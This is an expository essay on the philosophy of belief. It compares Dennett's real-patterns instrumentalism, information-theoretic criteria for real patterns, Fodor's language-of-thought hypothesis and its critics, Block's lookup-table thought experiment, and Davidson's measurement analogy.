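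His evidence from the history of science supports a more modest claim, that what one researcher calls noise may well contain a pattern that another can use. Astronomers studying starlight used to ignore the dark lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere adds to the spectrum. R. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to find out how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. But Griffin's pattern carried information about ozone, which an arbitrary component chosen in advance would not. McAllister's earlier paper, *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2011), goes further and concludes that the world contains all possible structures, in which case calling beliefs real would tell us nothing about them.

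### Will Ella kill herself?

Dennett would presumably not want to count coincidences as real patterns. In the case of Ella, he accepts a consequence of his view that many people would see as an objection to it.

Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of Ella, a detailed account of her beliefs, desires and intentions. Their accounts include her quirks, such as thinking that she should get her queen out early at chess. They agree on her general outlook but not on every point, because each idealises her a little differently. Over many predictions they do equally well. Sometimes both are right or both are wrong. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find anything in these failures that would help him improve his account.

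Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett argues that even if she does, this need not show that Brown understood her better. Jones will attribute his error to noise, and he is as entitled to do so as Brown was when he wrongly predicted whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

Dennett thinks some interpretations can be ruled out. If someone insists that Ella never meant to die, and explains that she took the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates because of some further fantasy, we can reject that account as absurd. Dennett also considers the objection that a closer look would have favoured Brown, because in the last few hundred milliseconds before Ella pulls the trigger, something in her brain must surely indicate what she is about to do. He agrees, but says that looking for it means dropping down to the design or physical stance. Both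 interpreters had agreed to ignore such details for the sake of practical prediction.

Dennett concludes that there could be two different but equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, with no deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs. An observer would choose between them on practical grounds. For this reason, he considers himself less of a realist than Donald Davidson. Both accept W. V. Quine's principle that two translations of a language can fit all the evidence equally well, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson finds this harmless because he thinks the translations differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. But Brown and Jones will sometimes bet against each other, which a difference in temperature scales would never give them reason to do. As Dennett describes them, they also disagree about which parts of Ella's behaviour are pattern and which are noise.

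Dennett grants that the tie will often break in the end, because one interpretation extends better to new cases or fits into a larger theory. He claims only that this needn't always happen, and he makes the claim conditional on Fodor being wrong. If Ella's brain contained sentences that stated her beliefs, a good enough neuroscientist could read them and see whether Brown or Jones was right.

A made-up example shows a further difficulty. Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They agree and are right 850 times, agree and are wrong 50 times, and disagree 100 times, when each is right half the time. Both are therefore right 90% of the time. Given either man's predictions, a record of what Ella did takes 469 bits instead of 1,000.

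But someone who listens to both can do better. When Brown and Jones agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, she can treat the outcome as a coin toss. She needs only 379 bits. Stating two interpretations takes more bits than stating one, but she needs those extra bits only once, and she saves another 90 bits on every further thousand predictions. Given enough data, the shortest of these three descriptions is therefore the one that leaves open whether Ella will kill herself.

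Dennett could reply that this isn't an interpretation, because it doesn't describe one agent with a consistent set of beliefs. That is true, but then his reason for preferring Brown's account or Jones's to the combination can't be that it compresses more. A defender of Davidson could say that Ella's real beliefs are the ones that every good interpreter would attribute to her, and that there is no fact about whether she has the others. This would leave some questions about Ella without an answer, but it wouldn't require two conflicting patterns to both be real.

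### Patterns that keep working

William Wilkerson's 1997 paper *Real Patterns and Real Problems* is subtitled "Making Dennett Respectable on Patterns and Beliefs". Others have since tried to tighten Dennett's criterion. The most influential attempt began with Don Ross's essay *Rainforest Realism* (2000), and Ross developed it with James Ladyman in the book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007).

Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it also predicts data not used to find it. In their terms, one thing *projects* another if the second can be calculated from the first. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a planet will be next year from the current positions and speeds of several bodies. A pattern is projectible if it allows such calculations for many cases not yet observed. One case isn't enough, because a computer could simply contain the rule "given this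 input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez point out that the same trick would work for many cases if someone bundled them into one very large case. They prevent this by requiring the program that does the calculation to be trivially short.

The alternating pattern in the coin tosses fails this test because, if the woman keeps tossing her coin, it will be right only about half the time. Ana's belief that it will rain does much better. If we attributed it to her because she picked up an umbrella, we can also predict that she will bring in the washing and say yes if a neighbour asks whether it's going to rain. These are new data, and we could easily have been wrong about them.

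McAllister objects that projectibility depends on an arbitrary threshold. He argues that every pattern is present in the new data with some amount of noise, so a pattern can fail only by having more noise than before, and he sees no reason why that should make it unreal. For coin tosses, however, the threshold isn't arbitrary, because a pattern that is wrong half the time saves no bits and a bettor can't make money from it.

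He also imagines a final data set that contains every observation scientists will ever make. He says the order in which they found the patterns in it can't determine which ones are real. This is correct, but it does little to weaken the case for projectibility. If the final data set includes all the tosses the woman ever makes, her first twenty are a tiny part of it, and describing the whole set as alternating doesn't make it any shorter to record. Projectibility is useful to us because we never have the final data set, and testing a pattern on new data is the best substitute.

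Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that successful prediction bears on reality because a projectible pattern indicates *modal structure*, which covers what could or must happen as well as what does happen. In Kepler's model of the solar system, for example, Venus orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so it must show a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ladyman and Nefdt add that successful prediction doesn't guarantee that a model represents modal structure accurately, though realists take persistent success as a sign that it does.

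Their own example shows that it can fall far short of proof. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets accurately by combining many circular motions. Their model was projectible, so by this standard it captured something real about where planets appear in the sky. But the planets don't move in those circles. An eliminativist like Churchland could say that beliefs are like the circles, and that folk psychology captures a real pattern in what people do but is wrong about why they do it. Dennett would probably not mind, since he never claimed that a belief is a separate part of the machinery that produces behaviour. Anyone who thinks beliefs are more than a pattern in behaviour needs evidence besides projectibility.

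Projectibility doesn't help with Ella either. Brown and Jones both predict new data, and they do it equally well.

### Patterns that nothing simpler can replace

Ladyman and Ross also want to exclude patterns that we could ignore without losing any information about the world, so they add a second condition. It requires that the pattern carry information about some data in a form with less *logical depth* than the bit map, and that no physically possible device could project those data using another real pattern with even less logical depth. Logical depth is the number of steps that the shortest program for something takes to produce it, so it measures computing time rather than program length.

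This helps answer the objection that the physics of Nozick's Martians makes Ana's beliefs redundant. Only a simpler pattern can make another one redundant, and the physical calculation takes vastly more steps. Dennett says something similar about Churchland. A complete neuroscience would no doubt predict some of what folk psychology treats as noise, but if it is hardly shorter than the bit map, people won't give up talking about beliefs to use it. He allows that someone might find a better general-purpose system.

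McAllister objects that the second condition relies on physics to say which devices are possible, when the purpose was to find out what the world contains. Ladyman and Ross probably wouldn't mind this, since their book, *Metaphysics Naturalized* by subtitle, bases metaphysics on science. He also objects that the condition allows at most one real pattern in any data set, which would be a serious fault because the sea-level data contain three. But a simpler pattern excludes another only if it is enough to calculate the data in full, and none of the three patterns is enough to do that.

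Suñé and Martínez make the opposite objection, that the definition counts too many things as patterns. They use a version based on Kolmogorov complexity instead of logical depth, but say that their argument would also work with depth. In their example, a data set D consists of 600 megabytes of random digits, called A, written out twice. A is clearly a pattern in D, because a program that already has A only needs to print it twice. The first third of A, which they call A1, also counts as a pattern, because a program that has A1 can print D with about 400 megabytes of further information, instead of the 600 it would need without A1.

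We can now add 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits to the end of A1 and call the result Q. Q still carries the information in A1. Only a simpler pattern from which one can calculate the whole of D could exclude Q, and no such pattern exists, because nothing shorter than 600 megabytes is enough. So Q counts as real, even though the extra digits are useless for describing D.

Suñé and Martínez repair this by comparing patterns with each other. Let K(D|P) be the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can use P as an input. Then Q is dispensable for describing D if there is another pattern P such that

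K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

In words, P is simpler than Q, and someone who already has P gains nothing from also having Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one data set and isn't dispensable for describing it. A1 now makes Q dispensable, as it should. But the definition still counts A, A1 and any other long stretch of A as real, although someone who has A needs none of the others.

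Some of this breadth is deliberate, since the criterion is meant to include partial patterns. Biologists study CpG islands, which are stretches of DNA where one particular pair of bases is unusually common. Knowing where they are isn't enough to reconstruct the genome, but they are still an important pattern in it. A single belief is presumably a partial pattern too, since it accounts for only a small part of what a person does.

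Ana's belief that it will rain, together with a few desires, explains why she takes her umbrella, brings in the washing and warns her neighbour. If taking her umbrella were all she ever did about rain, we could replace the belief with something simpler, such as a habit of taking it whenever her phone shows a picture of a cloud. But that habit doesn't explain the washing or the warning. We would have to add a habit for each, and the list would soon take longer to state than the belief and desires.

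Ella's case largely fits Dennett's view. The record of her behaviour takes 469 bits with Brown's predictions alone and 379 with Jones's as well, so each interpretation adds something to the other.

The coin tosses are still a problem, because Suñé and Martínez don't require a pattern to hold in new cases. In a language with a short word for "alternating", the pattern shortens the record of the woman's twenty tosses, and no simpler pattern does the same. So their test needs to be combined with a requirement of projectibility. They admit a related weakness, that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result a data set. They reply that only bona fide data should count, meaning data from actual research, but they leave the exact definition of "bona fide" for another occasion, and a record of real coin tosses would seem to qualify.

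Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, calls invented counterexamples of this kind "philosophically perverse patterns". She thinks critics who rely on them misunderstand what a definition of patterns is for, because the definition alone shouldn't decide which substantive patterns to accept. This is a reasonable answer for a biologist, who has plenty of other reasons to take CpG islands seriously. It is less useful in a dispute about beliefs, where people disagree about whether there are any other reasons to take them seriously.

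### How much interpretation does the pattern need?

Tyler Millhouse, who also wrote *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, proposes a different test in *Really Real Patterns* (2022). He asks how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern, rather than how short a description of the data is. An interpretation is a rule that maps the system's physical states to the corresponding states of the pattern. If a short program can compute a faithful interpretation, the system instantiates the pattern well. The longer the program has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be, so reality is a matter of degree.

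Someone could claim that a stone is playing chess. The stone's atoms are always moving, so it never returns to exactly the same state, and she could write a table that pairs each state with a position in some famous game. But she would have to add a new entry for every move, and all the information about the chess would come from her table. For the chess player in the Game of Life, an observer can use one fixed rule for which streams of gliders stand for which moves, both in this game and in any later one.

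How well the alternating coin tosses do on Millhouse's test depends on what we count as the system. If it is the written record of twenty tosses, a very short program can interpret it as alternating, and the pattern is as real as any. If it is the coin, the interpretation will need a correction for about half of all later tosses, so the program will grow for as long as the woman keeps tossing. The test is therefore a good way to catch people who read too much into a system, but we still have to ask whether the pattern continues.

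The test might also break the tie between Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella. If a short program could work out the beliefs Brown attributes to her from her physical state, while only a very long one could work out those Jones attributes to her, then Brown's interpretation would be better. Dennett denies that anything deeper than their track records could settle the matter, but the difference in program length would. There may be no such difference, though, and a small one could depend on the programming language.

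We don't yet know how real Ana's belief is by Millhouse's test, because no one has written a program that takes the physical state of a person's brain and body and computes whether she believes that it will rain. Dennett thinks that when we talk about beliefs we indirectly measure something spread through the dispositions of the whole brain and body. If so, the program might have to be extremely long, and Ana's belief would then be only weakly real, however well it predicts what she does. Millhouse's realism is stronger than Dennett's, but beliefs are less certain to qualify for it, and whether Ana's does may depend on how her brain is organised.

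## Why does Fodor hold that beliefs are inner sentences?

Jerry Fodor thought he knew, in outline, how Ana's brain must be organised if she really has beliefs. He set out his answer, the representational theory of mind, in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987).

According to Fodor's theory, to believe that p is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner token that means that p. (A token is a single occurrence of a symbol, so "banana" contains three tokens of the letter "a".) To think is to have a series of these inner tokens, each of which helps to cause the next.

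According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, each kind of attitude has its own relation. Fodor pictured these relations as boxes, an image he took from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. If Ana believes that it will rain, a token with that meaning is in her belief box. If she wants it to rain, a token of the same type is in her desire box. The boxes stand for ways of using a token, not places in the brain. For example, a token can be used as a premise in reasoning or as a goal in planning.

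The claims so far allow a token to mean something without having parts, as a car's oil warning light does. *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (2020) therefore lists a further claim, that the tokens are structured like sentences. If Ana thinks that John loves Mary, her token has parts that mean John, Mary and loving, and their arrangement determines who loves whom. Crane stresses in *The Language of Thought* that supporters mean this literally, though they don't expect to find tiny letters in the brain. Fodor accepts any physical property of the symbols that enters into causal laws, and in real computers the relevant properties are electromagnetic.

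Fodor also needs to explain what makes a token mean *rain*. His answer in 1987 was roughly that rain causes tokens of that type, and anything else that causes them does so only because rain does. For example, a lawn sprinkler outside the window might trigger Ana's symbol for rain because it looks and sounds like rain. If rain no longer triggered the symbol, sprinklers wouldn't either, but if Ana learned to tell sprinklers from rain, rain would still trigger it.

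On this account, what a symbol means doesn't depend on its role among her other beliefs. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, points out that Fodor was willing to accept that a creature's entire mental life could therefore consist of the thought that three is a prime number. Dennett doesn't call this crazy, but his own view is very different. He thinks an observer can only test a whole combination of beliefs and desires.

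### Why symbols?

In the opening chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor praises how well folk psychology works. Dennett replies that even its critics praise it, and that its usefulness doesn't show that there are sentences in the head. Fodor partly agrees. In a note to that chapter, which Bermúdez (2006) reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology*, he says it isn't obvious why a theory couldn't be both indispensable and false.

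In 1975 his main argument was that the only remotely plausible theories of thinking treated it as computation, and that computation needs symbols to work on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* summarises the resulting view as the claim that the brain is a computer and thinking is a computational process. This argument gets weaker whenever someone comes up with a plausible alternative. Fodor's argument from mental causation explains why he found computation so attractive in the first place:

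1. Beliefs and desires cause actions and further beliefs, and what they cause makes sense given what they mean.
2. A cause in the brain acts through its physical properties, and its meaning isn't one of them.
3. Computers show how physical properties can stand in for meaning. A computer responds only to the form of its symbols, but a designer can match form to meaning so that the results make sense.
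4. Nobody has a better explanation of how meaning and causation fit together.

So beliefs and desires are probably symbols that act through their form.

Suppose Ana's belief box contains the tokens RAIN and IF RAIN THEN UMBRELLA. A mechanism searches the box for any token of the form IF X THEN Y. If there is another token with the same shape as X, the mechanism writes a copy of Y, which in this case is UMBRELLA. It responds only to shapes, so it would do the same with nonsense words. But whenever the first two tokens are true, the new one is true as well.

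Fodor thinks that people who treat beliefs as mere dispositions have to reject the first premise, because they can't take it literally when someone says that the mere thought of giving a lecture makes him ill. But Dennett does treat beliefs as causes, as when a "Free Lunch" sign draws a crowd by changing what people believe. If a belief counts as a cause because changing it would change the behaviour, it needn't be a separate object with a shape. A critic can also accept the first three premises and reject the fourth. Computers show that one kind of machine can reason by form alone, but brains may not be machines of that kind.

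### Why symbols with parts?

Fodor has two further arguments that thoughts are built from reusable parts. One is that thought is *productive*, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have. But her brain is finite. The only known way for a finite system to have an unlimited range of meaningful states is to combine a limited stock of parts according to rules, so Fodor concludes that thoughts have parts.

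A small stock of parts can be combined into a very large number of thoughts. With names for 100 people and 50 verbs like "loves", there are 500,000 thoughts of the form "John loves Mary". Adding the verb "thinks" gives another 50 million of the form "Sue thinks that John loves Mary", and using it twice gives another five billion.

The weak point of the argument is the claim that there is no limit to the number of thoughts a person can have. Someone who had a new thought every second for eighty years would have about 2.5 billion, and a critic may refuse to speculate about what she could think if she lived forever. But the critic would still have to explain how she can understand a new thought as soon as it comes up.

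In *True Believers*, Dennett gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on infinity, and he calls it the best simple case for a language of thought. When engineers give a system ten per cent more inputs or vocabulary, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. The brain has somehow avoided this, since it is compact and fast but can learn new words and theories almost without limit. It must therefore use some economical and extendable way of representing things, and the only example we have is human language. Dennett sums up the argument as "what else could it be?" and thinks it is a good reason to pursue the hypothesis. He adds in a note, however, that every model of a language of thought proposed by then had also run into some form of explosive growth.

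In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) rely more on *systematicity*. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Not all abilities are like this. A tourist with a phrasebook may know how to ask where the station is without being able to say anything else about stations. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets out the argument in steps. People who understand the sentence "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts. If the ability to think is systematic in the same way, thoughts must have parts too. The argument connects language and thought by assuming that understanding a sentence means grasping the thought it expresses.

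That connection makes the evidence hard to interpret. Adults who can think both thoughts can also say both sentences, so they may have become able to think both by learning a language. It would help to know whether animals think systematically, but we can't ask a monkey who knows a leopard is chasing her whether she can imagine chasing the leopard.

Having parts also isn't enough to explain systematicity. As the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued, an inner language could have a grammar that allows "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so Fodor has to assume a grammar that allows such rearrangements. And systematic representations don't have to be sentences. A map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church. Fodor and Pylyshyn aimed their argument at neural-network models of the mind, which they thought could explain systematicity only by implementing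 sentence-like symbols.

Dennett claims in his review that an instrumentalist can adapt Fodor's arguments for sentence-like structure, but he doesn't show how. For systematicity, an instrumentalist could argue that to credit Ana with the thought that John loves Mary, an interpreter needs evidence that she can tell John from Mary and the lover from the loved. The same evidence supports crediting her with the thought that Mary loves John. Her thoughts would then be systematic because of what it takes to attribute them, whatever is in her head. This explains why we attribute related thoughts together, but not how her brain produces behaviour that fits all of them.

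### Getting the queen out early

Dennett's best-known objection comes from *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), his review of *The Language of Thought*. A designer of chess programs had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

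Suppose, for example, that a chess program counts the squares its pieces could move to and picks the move that makes this count highest. After both sides have moved the king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can reach four squares from its starting position, but it could reach thirteen from h5, on the right-hand edge of the board. Moving a knight or a bishop gains much less. So the program brings its queen out early, though its only rule is to maximize this count.

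Fodor says the chess program is a harder case than beliefs that people never think about. Ana believes that this is the 21st century even in months when it never crosses her mind, and it would be odd if her brain had to keep a token active all that time. Fodor therefore requires a token only for an *occurrent* belief, one that is currently active. For other beliefs, a disposition to produce a token is enough. He suggests that Ana's dispositional beliefs are whatever follows from her occurrent ones by principles of inference that she accepts. Taken literally, this gives people far too many beliefs, because anyone who has thought about the axioms of arithmetic and accepts ordinary logic would believe every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Fodor doesn't mind some vagueness here, because he thinks merely dispositional beliefs don't cause anything. That reason doesn't apply to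 the chess program, which really does operate on the principle about the queen.

He also rejects the easy reply that the program at least represents its more detailed rules. A designer can build any rule into the wiring instead of writing it down, and every machine must have some rules built in. If all of its rules were merely written down, the machine would do nothing when turned on, like a blackboard with the rules on it.

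Fodor responds by distinguishing rules from data. The chess program works out its moves from representations of the board, so his theory is true of the program only if these are explicit. The rules that take it from one representation to the next can be explicit but needn't be. "Get the queen out early" would need its own token only if consulting it were a step in the program's operations. Fodor's motto is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He treats thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process as the core cases, and doesn't require a token for every belief we attribute in everyday life.

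Fodor compares this to chemistry. The Charles River doesn't refute the claim that water is H2O, because chemists have independent grounds for saying that the river isn't pure water. It isn't clear that Fodor has independent grounds for his exceptions. He defines the core cases as steps in a mental process, but he has already defined a mental process as a series of tokens. Unless there is another way to find the steps, his theory can't fail in the core cases. A programmer can test for the steps in a chess program by altering the stored board and seeing whether the next move changes. With people, psychologists mostly have to infer the steps from mistakes and reaction times.

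It is also unclear how much of folk psychology the core cases include. Ella, whose behaviour Brown and Jones try to predict, has the same habit as the chess program. We often explain people's habits by attributing beliefs to them, for example by saying that someone thinks he must never show weakness. If most such beliefs are like the one about the queen, Fodor has defended a much smaller part of folk psychology than he seems to promise.

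The mismatch also goes the other way, since tying a shoelace may involve many operations on symbols in the nervous system that nobody would call beliefs. This doesn't worry Fodor either, because molecular physics supports the everyday distinction between liquids and solids even though, as he puts it, the nearest scientific category to liquids includes glass. But Dennett asks what Fodor would say about inner states that have meanings and cause behaviour but aren't enough like beliefs to support common sense. He compares Fodor's realism to early realism about genes. Treating genes as words in a language of inheritance was an oversimplification, but it helped biologists discover the mechanisms that later showed where it was wrong. Dennett is happy for psychologists to try Fodor's theory in the same spirit, with instrumentalism to fall back on.

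### Why do beliefs look so definite?

Fodor can offer another reason to expect sentences in the head. We describe beliefs with sentences, which are exact enough to distinguish Ana's belief that it will rain from the belief that it will probably be wet. If her brain contains sentences, that would explain why sentences describe her beliefs so well.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines a "syntactoscope", an instrument that detects the form of the inner sentences without regard to their meaning. According to Dennett, Fodor would count beliefs as real only if this instrument revealed the same pattern we see in behaviour, but with less noise.

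Dennett instead attributes the definiteness to language. His fourth figure is meant to illustrate this. In it, repeatedly taking the majority colour of three neighbouring dots turned a blurred scatter into bars. If each dot in a column has a 70% chance of being black, the chance that at least two of three are black is 78%. If each dot has a 30% chance, the chance of a black majority is 22%. Repeating the procedure therefore tends to push dark grey towards black and light grey towards white.

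Putting Ana's state of mind into words may have a similar effect. If she vaguely expects rain and a neighbour asks whether it's going to rain, she will probably say yes, and her answer will sound as definite as if she were certain. Dennett borrows Churchland's description of an utterance as a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional "solid" in the speaker's brain. *True Believers* gives a comic example about desire, in which a customer asks for some baked beans and the waiter asks how many. If restaurants insisted on an answer, people would give a number, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they had wanted exactly that number all along. Dennett accepts that people sometimes come to believe that a particular sentence is true, but he thinks this is a special case and a poor model for belief in general.

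He also has an explanation for why people's thinking can follow rules that aren't written in their heads. Selection or learning tends to lead a system to good rules of thought because they work. Birds' wings likewise conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Fodor can accept this explanation for rules, as he did with the queen, and still hold that the contents of thoughts must be explicit.

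The metaphor gives no evidence about brains. Fodor could reply that language is made of separate words because thought already was. A better test would be to look for definite, sentence-like thoughts in infants and animals, who have no language to sharpen them.

### Could the right behaviour be enough?

If Dennett is right, Ana would be a believer even if the syntactoscope found nothing. Some philosophers who don't share Fodor's theory still think Dennett gives too little weight to what happens inside her.

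In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagines a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and tries to tell whether it is a person. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence.

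Christopher Peacocke (1983) extends the idea to all behaviour in *Sense and Content*. He imagines a body that looks and acts like a normal person's but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list that specifies what a typical human would do, given any history and any present stimulation. We would be able to predict this body's behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict Ana's.

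Peacocke's case is troubling because the computer on Mars only looks up answers, not because it controls the body from far away. In *Where Am I?* (1978), Dennett imagines that surgeons move his brain to a vat in Houston, where it goes on controlling his body by radio. It seems natural to say that the radio links just act as very long nerves and that he still has beliefs.

The compactness reply is that no such list could exist. Suppose a judge makes only 20 remarks and has 1,000 sensible choices each time. The machine would need around 10^60 replies, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Stuart Shieber (2007) develops this reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, arguing that a long enough test rules out any lookup table that could fit into the known universe. So if something with a head the size of ours keeps up a sensible conversation, we can be sure it isn't using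 a table.

This reply allows behaviour to remain *evidence* of belief. Block anticipated the reply and answered that the limit is only a fact about physics. If matter could store unlimited information in a small space, the machine would be possible, and he thinks it would still be stupid.

Dennett could accept the machine as a believer, since he wrote that all it takes to be a believer is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Or he could make compactness part of having beliefs. The second option fits his idea that real patterns allow compression. The table is in effect a bit map of every possible conversation, and a much smaller mechanism that gave the same replies would have to exploit regularities in them. But then behaviour alone would not be enough for belief, and a discovery about Ana's insides could in principle show that she has none.

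Dennett goes some way towards this in *True Believers* when he says his criterion puts a "severe constraint" on what is inside a believer. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about temperature. Suppose engineers give it eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to shop for fuel. Its insides become far more complicated, and it is harder to imagine the device doing any other job. At some point it is reasonable to call some of its inner states representations of the room. Dennett, though, counts them as representations because of what they contribute to behaviour that the intentional stance already predicts, whereas Fodor thinks the behaviour counts as intelligent because of the representations.

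Block's machine doesn't help Fodor much either. It is full of sentences that cause its replies purely through their form, but it has no process that combines them as premises and draws conclusions. So inner sentences aren't sufficient for belief, because what the system does with them also matters. Compactness doesn't show that they are necessary, since a small mechanism might exploit the regularities in conversation without using anything like sentences.

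### The hypothesis after Fodor

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum (2023) defend the language of thought with more recent evidence in *The Best Game in Town*. They describe six properties that a representation in a language of thought typically has. They allow that the mind also uses other formats, such as images, and they don't argue that all thinking uses a single inner language.

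| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | The representation has separate parts, and one can change or disappear while the others stay the same. |
| Role-filler independence | The part that means John is the same whether John is the lover or the loved. |
| Predicate-argument structure | Some parts say something about others, as "is red" does about the ball in "the ball is red". |
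| Logical operators | There are parts that work like "not", "or" and "if". |
| Inferential promiscuity | The representation can serve as a premise in many kinds of reasoning, not just in one task. |
| Abstract content | It can represent a category such as fish without representing how any particular fish looks. |

A representation can have some of these properties without the others. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the properties tend to occur together, even in parts of the mind that have little to do with speech, and that a language of thought best explains why.

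Some of their evidence comes from vision. When people watch several moving objects, the visual system keeps a temporary record of each one, which psychologists call an object file. People can forget an object's colour and still remember which way it was tilted, so the record seems to have separate parts. People are also quicker to recognise a picture of a fish if the word "fish" appeared earlier on the same moving object than if it appeared on a different one. The word and the picture look nothing alike, so the record presumably includes something more abstract than an image.

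Evidence from infants is more relevant to Dennett's suggestion that language creates the definiteness of thought. In *Precursors of Logical Reasoning in Preverbal Human Infants*, Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed 12- and 19-month-olds scenes with two objects whose tops looked the same. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. When the infants saw which object was left behind, they could work out which one was in the cup. They looked longer when the cup turned out to contain the wrong object, as if they had reasoned "it's A or B, and it isn't A, so it's B".

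But an infant could get this right without symbols for "or" and "not", for example by guessing what was in the cup and replacing the guess when she saw that object elsewhere. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey (2016) used a harder task in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*. They hid one sticker in one pair of cups and another in a second pair, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The best choice is the other cup in that pair, which must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Three-year-olds tended to choose the cup that was certain to have a sticker, but two-and-a-half-year-olds didn't reliably. This makes it less likely that one-year-olds already have the full logical vocabulary, though younger children may have failed because the task demands more memory and attention.

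Sam McGrath and colleagues (2023) raise a different problem in *Properties of LoTs*, a reply to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. They ask whether the six properties are signs of a language of thought or what a language of thought is. If they are signs, someone has to identify the mechanism that makes them occur together. If they are what a language of thought consists in, any system that has them has a language of thought, whatever its mechanism, so a neural network could qualify.

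The evidence about vision also doesn't establish Fodor's claim about belief. An object file that records a fish is a representation in Ana's visual system, but we wouldn't ordinarily call it one of her beliefs, just as we wouldn't call the symbols involved in tying her shoelaces beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make a good case that parts of the mind use representations with sentence-like properties. To establish Fodor's theory, they would also have to show that believing something consists in having such a representation, at least in all the core cases. Without that, their conclusion is close to the weakened version of the hypothesis that Dennett, in 1981, expected to turn out correct.

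## What other positions lie between instrumentalism and realism?

Philosophers who reject Fodor's inner sentences don't all agree with Dennett. They disagree about whether there is a fact about what someone believes that doesn't depend on an interpreter, whether a belief requires an inner state that matches it, and whether beliefs cause behaviour. The example of Ana and her umbrella doesn't show these disagreements well, because almost everyone will say she believes it will rain. It is harder to say what people believe when they sincerely assert one thing but act as if the opposite were true.

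In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a white philosophy professor called Juliet. She has studied the evidence and often argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

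Schwitzgebel finds four verdicts on such cases in the work of other philosophers. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think belief governs our considered responses, so Juliet believes in equality. Gendler attributes Juliet's automatic reactions to an "alief" rather than a belief. On David Hunter's view, Juliet's conduct shows that she believes the opposite of what she says. Darrell Rowbottom's view implies that she shifts between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's view implies that she holds both at once.

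Fodor's followers can easily accept the last verdict, since a belief box can contain both a sentence and its negation. Eric Mandelbaum goes much further. According to *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), also by Schwitzgebel, he holds that anyone who hears the words "dogs are made of paper" believes them, while also believing that dogs are not made of paper.

### Two scales for one temperature

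Davidson compares attributing beliefs to measuring things. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, explains that on this view a believer needn't be causally related to a proposition, just as an object that weighs ten grams isn't causally related to the number ten. We use the number to say how heavy the object is. Similarly, we use the sentence "it will rain" to say what state of mind Ana is in, and the sentence doesn't have to be in her head.

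The comparison also explains how two different descriptions can both be correct. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski, 1994) quotes Davidson's example of someone who values three options at 1, 2 and 3. The numbers −17, −2 and 13 would do just as well. They come from multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32, much as you convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. Both conversions preserve the order of the numbers and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. They don't preserve ratios, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C (in Fahrenheit, the figures are 68 and 50). Whatever stays the same under every permitted conversion is a fact about the thing we are measuring.

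Davidson can therefore allow several correct interpretations of a person without denying that her beliefs are real. Similarly, as Pietroski points out, there is a fact about the temperature even though no single scale is the right one.

Dennett thinks the analogy is flawed, because Brown and Jones can make opposite bets about Ella. If one predicts that she will kill herself and the other that she won't, no rule converts one prediction into the other the way a rule converts Fahrenheit readings into Celsius.

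Dennett describes another case in a footnote. Two people agree completely about what a machine will do, but they think it is running different programs. Both think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. Davidson could call this a difference of scale, since the two observers make the same predictions. But then whether the machine made a mistake would depend on the scale, just as whether one thing is twice as hot as another depends on the temperature scale. This would be hard to accept in the case of people, since we often attribute beliefs precisely to explain their mistakes.

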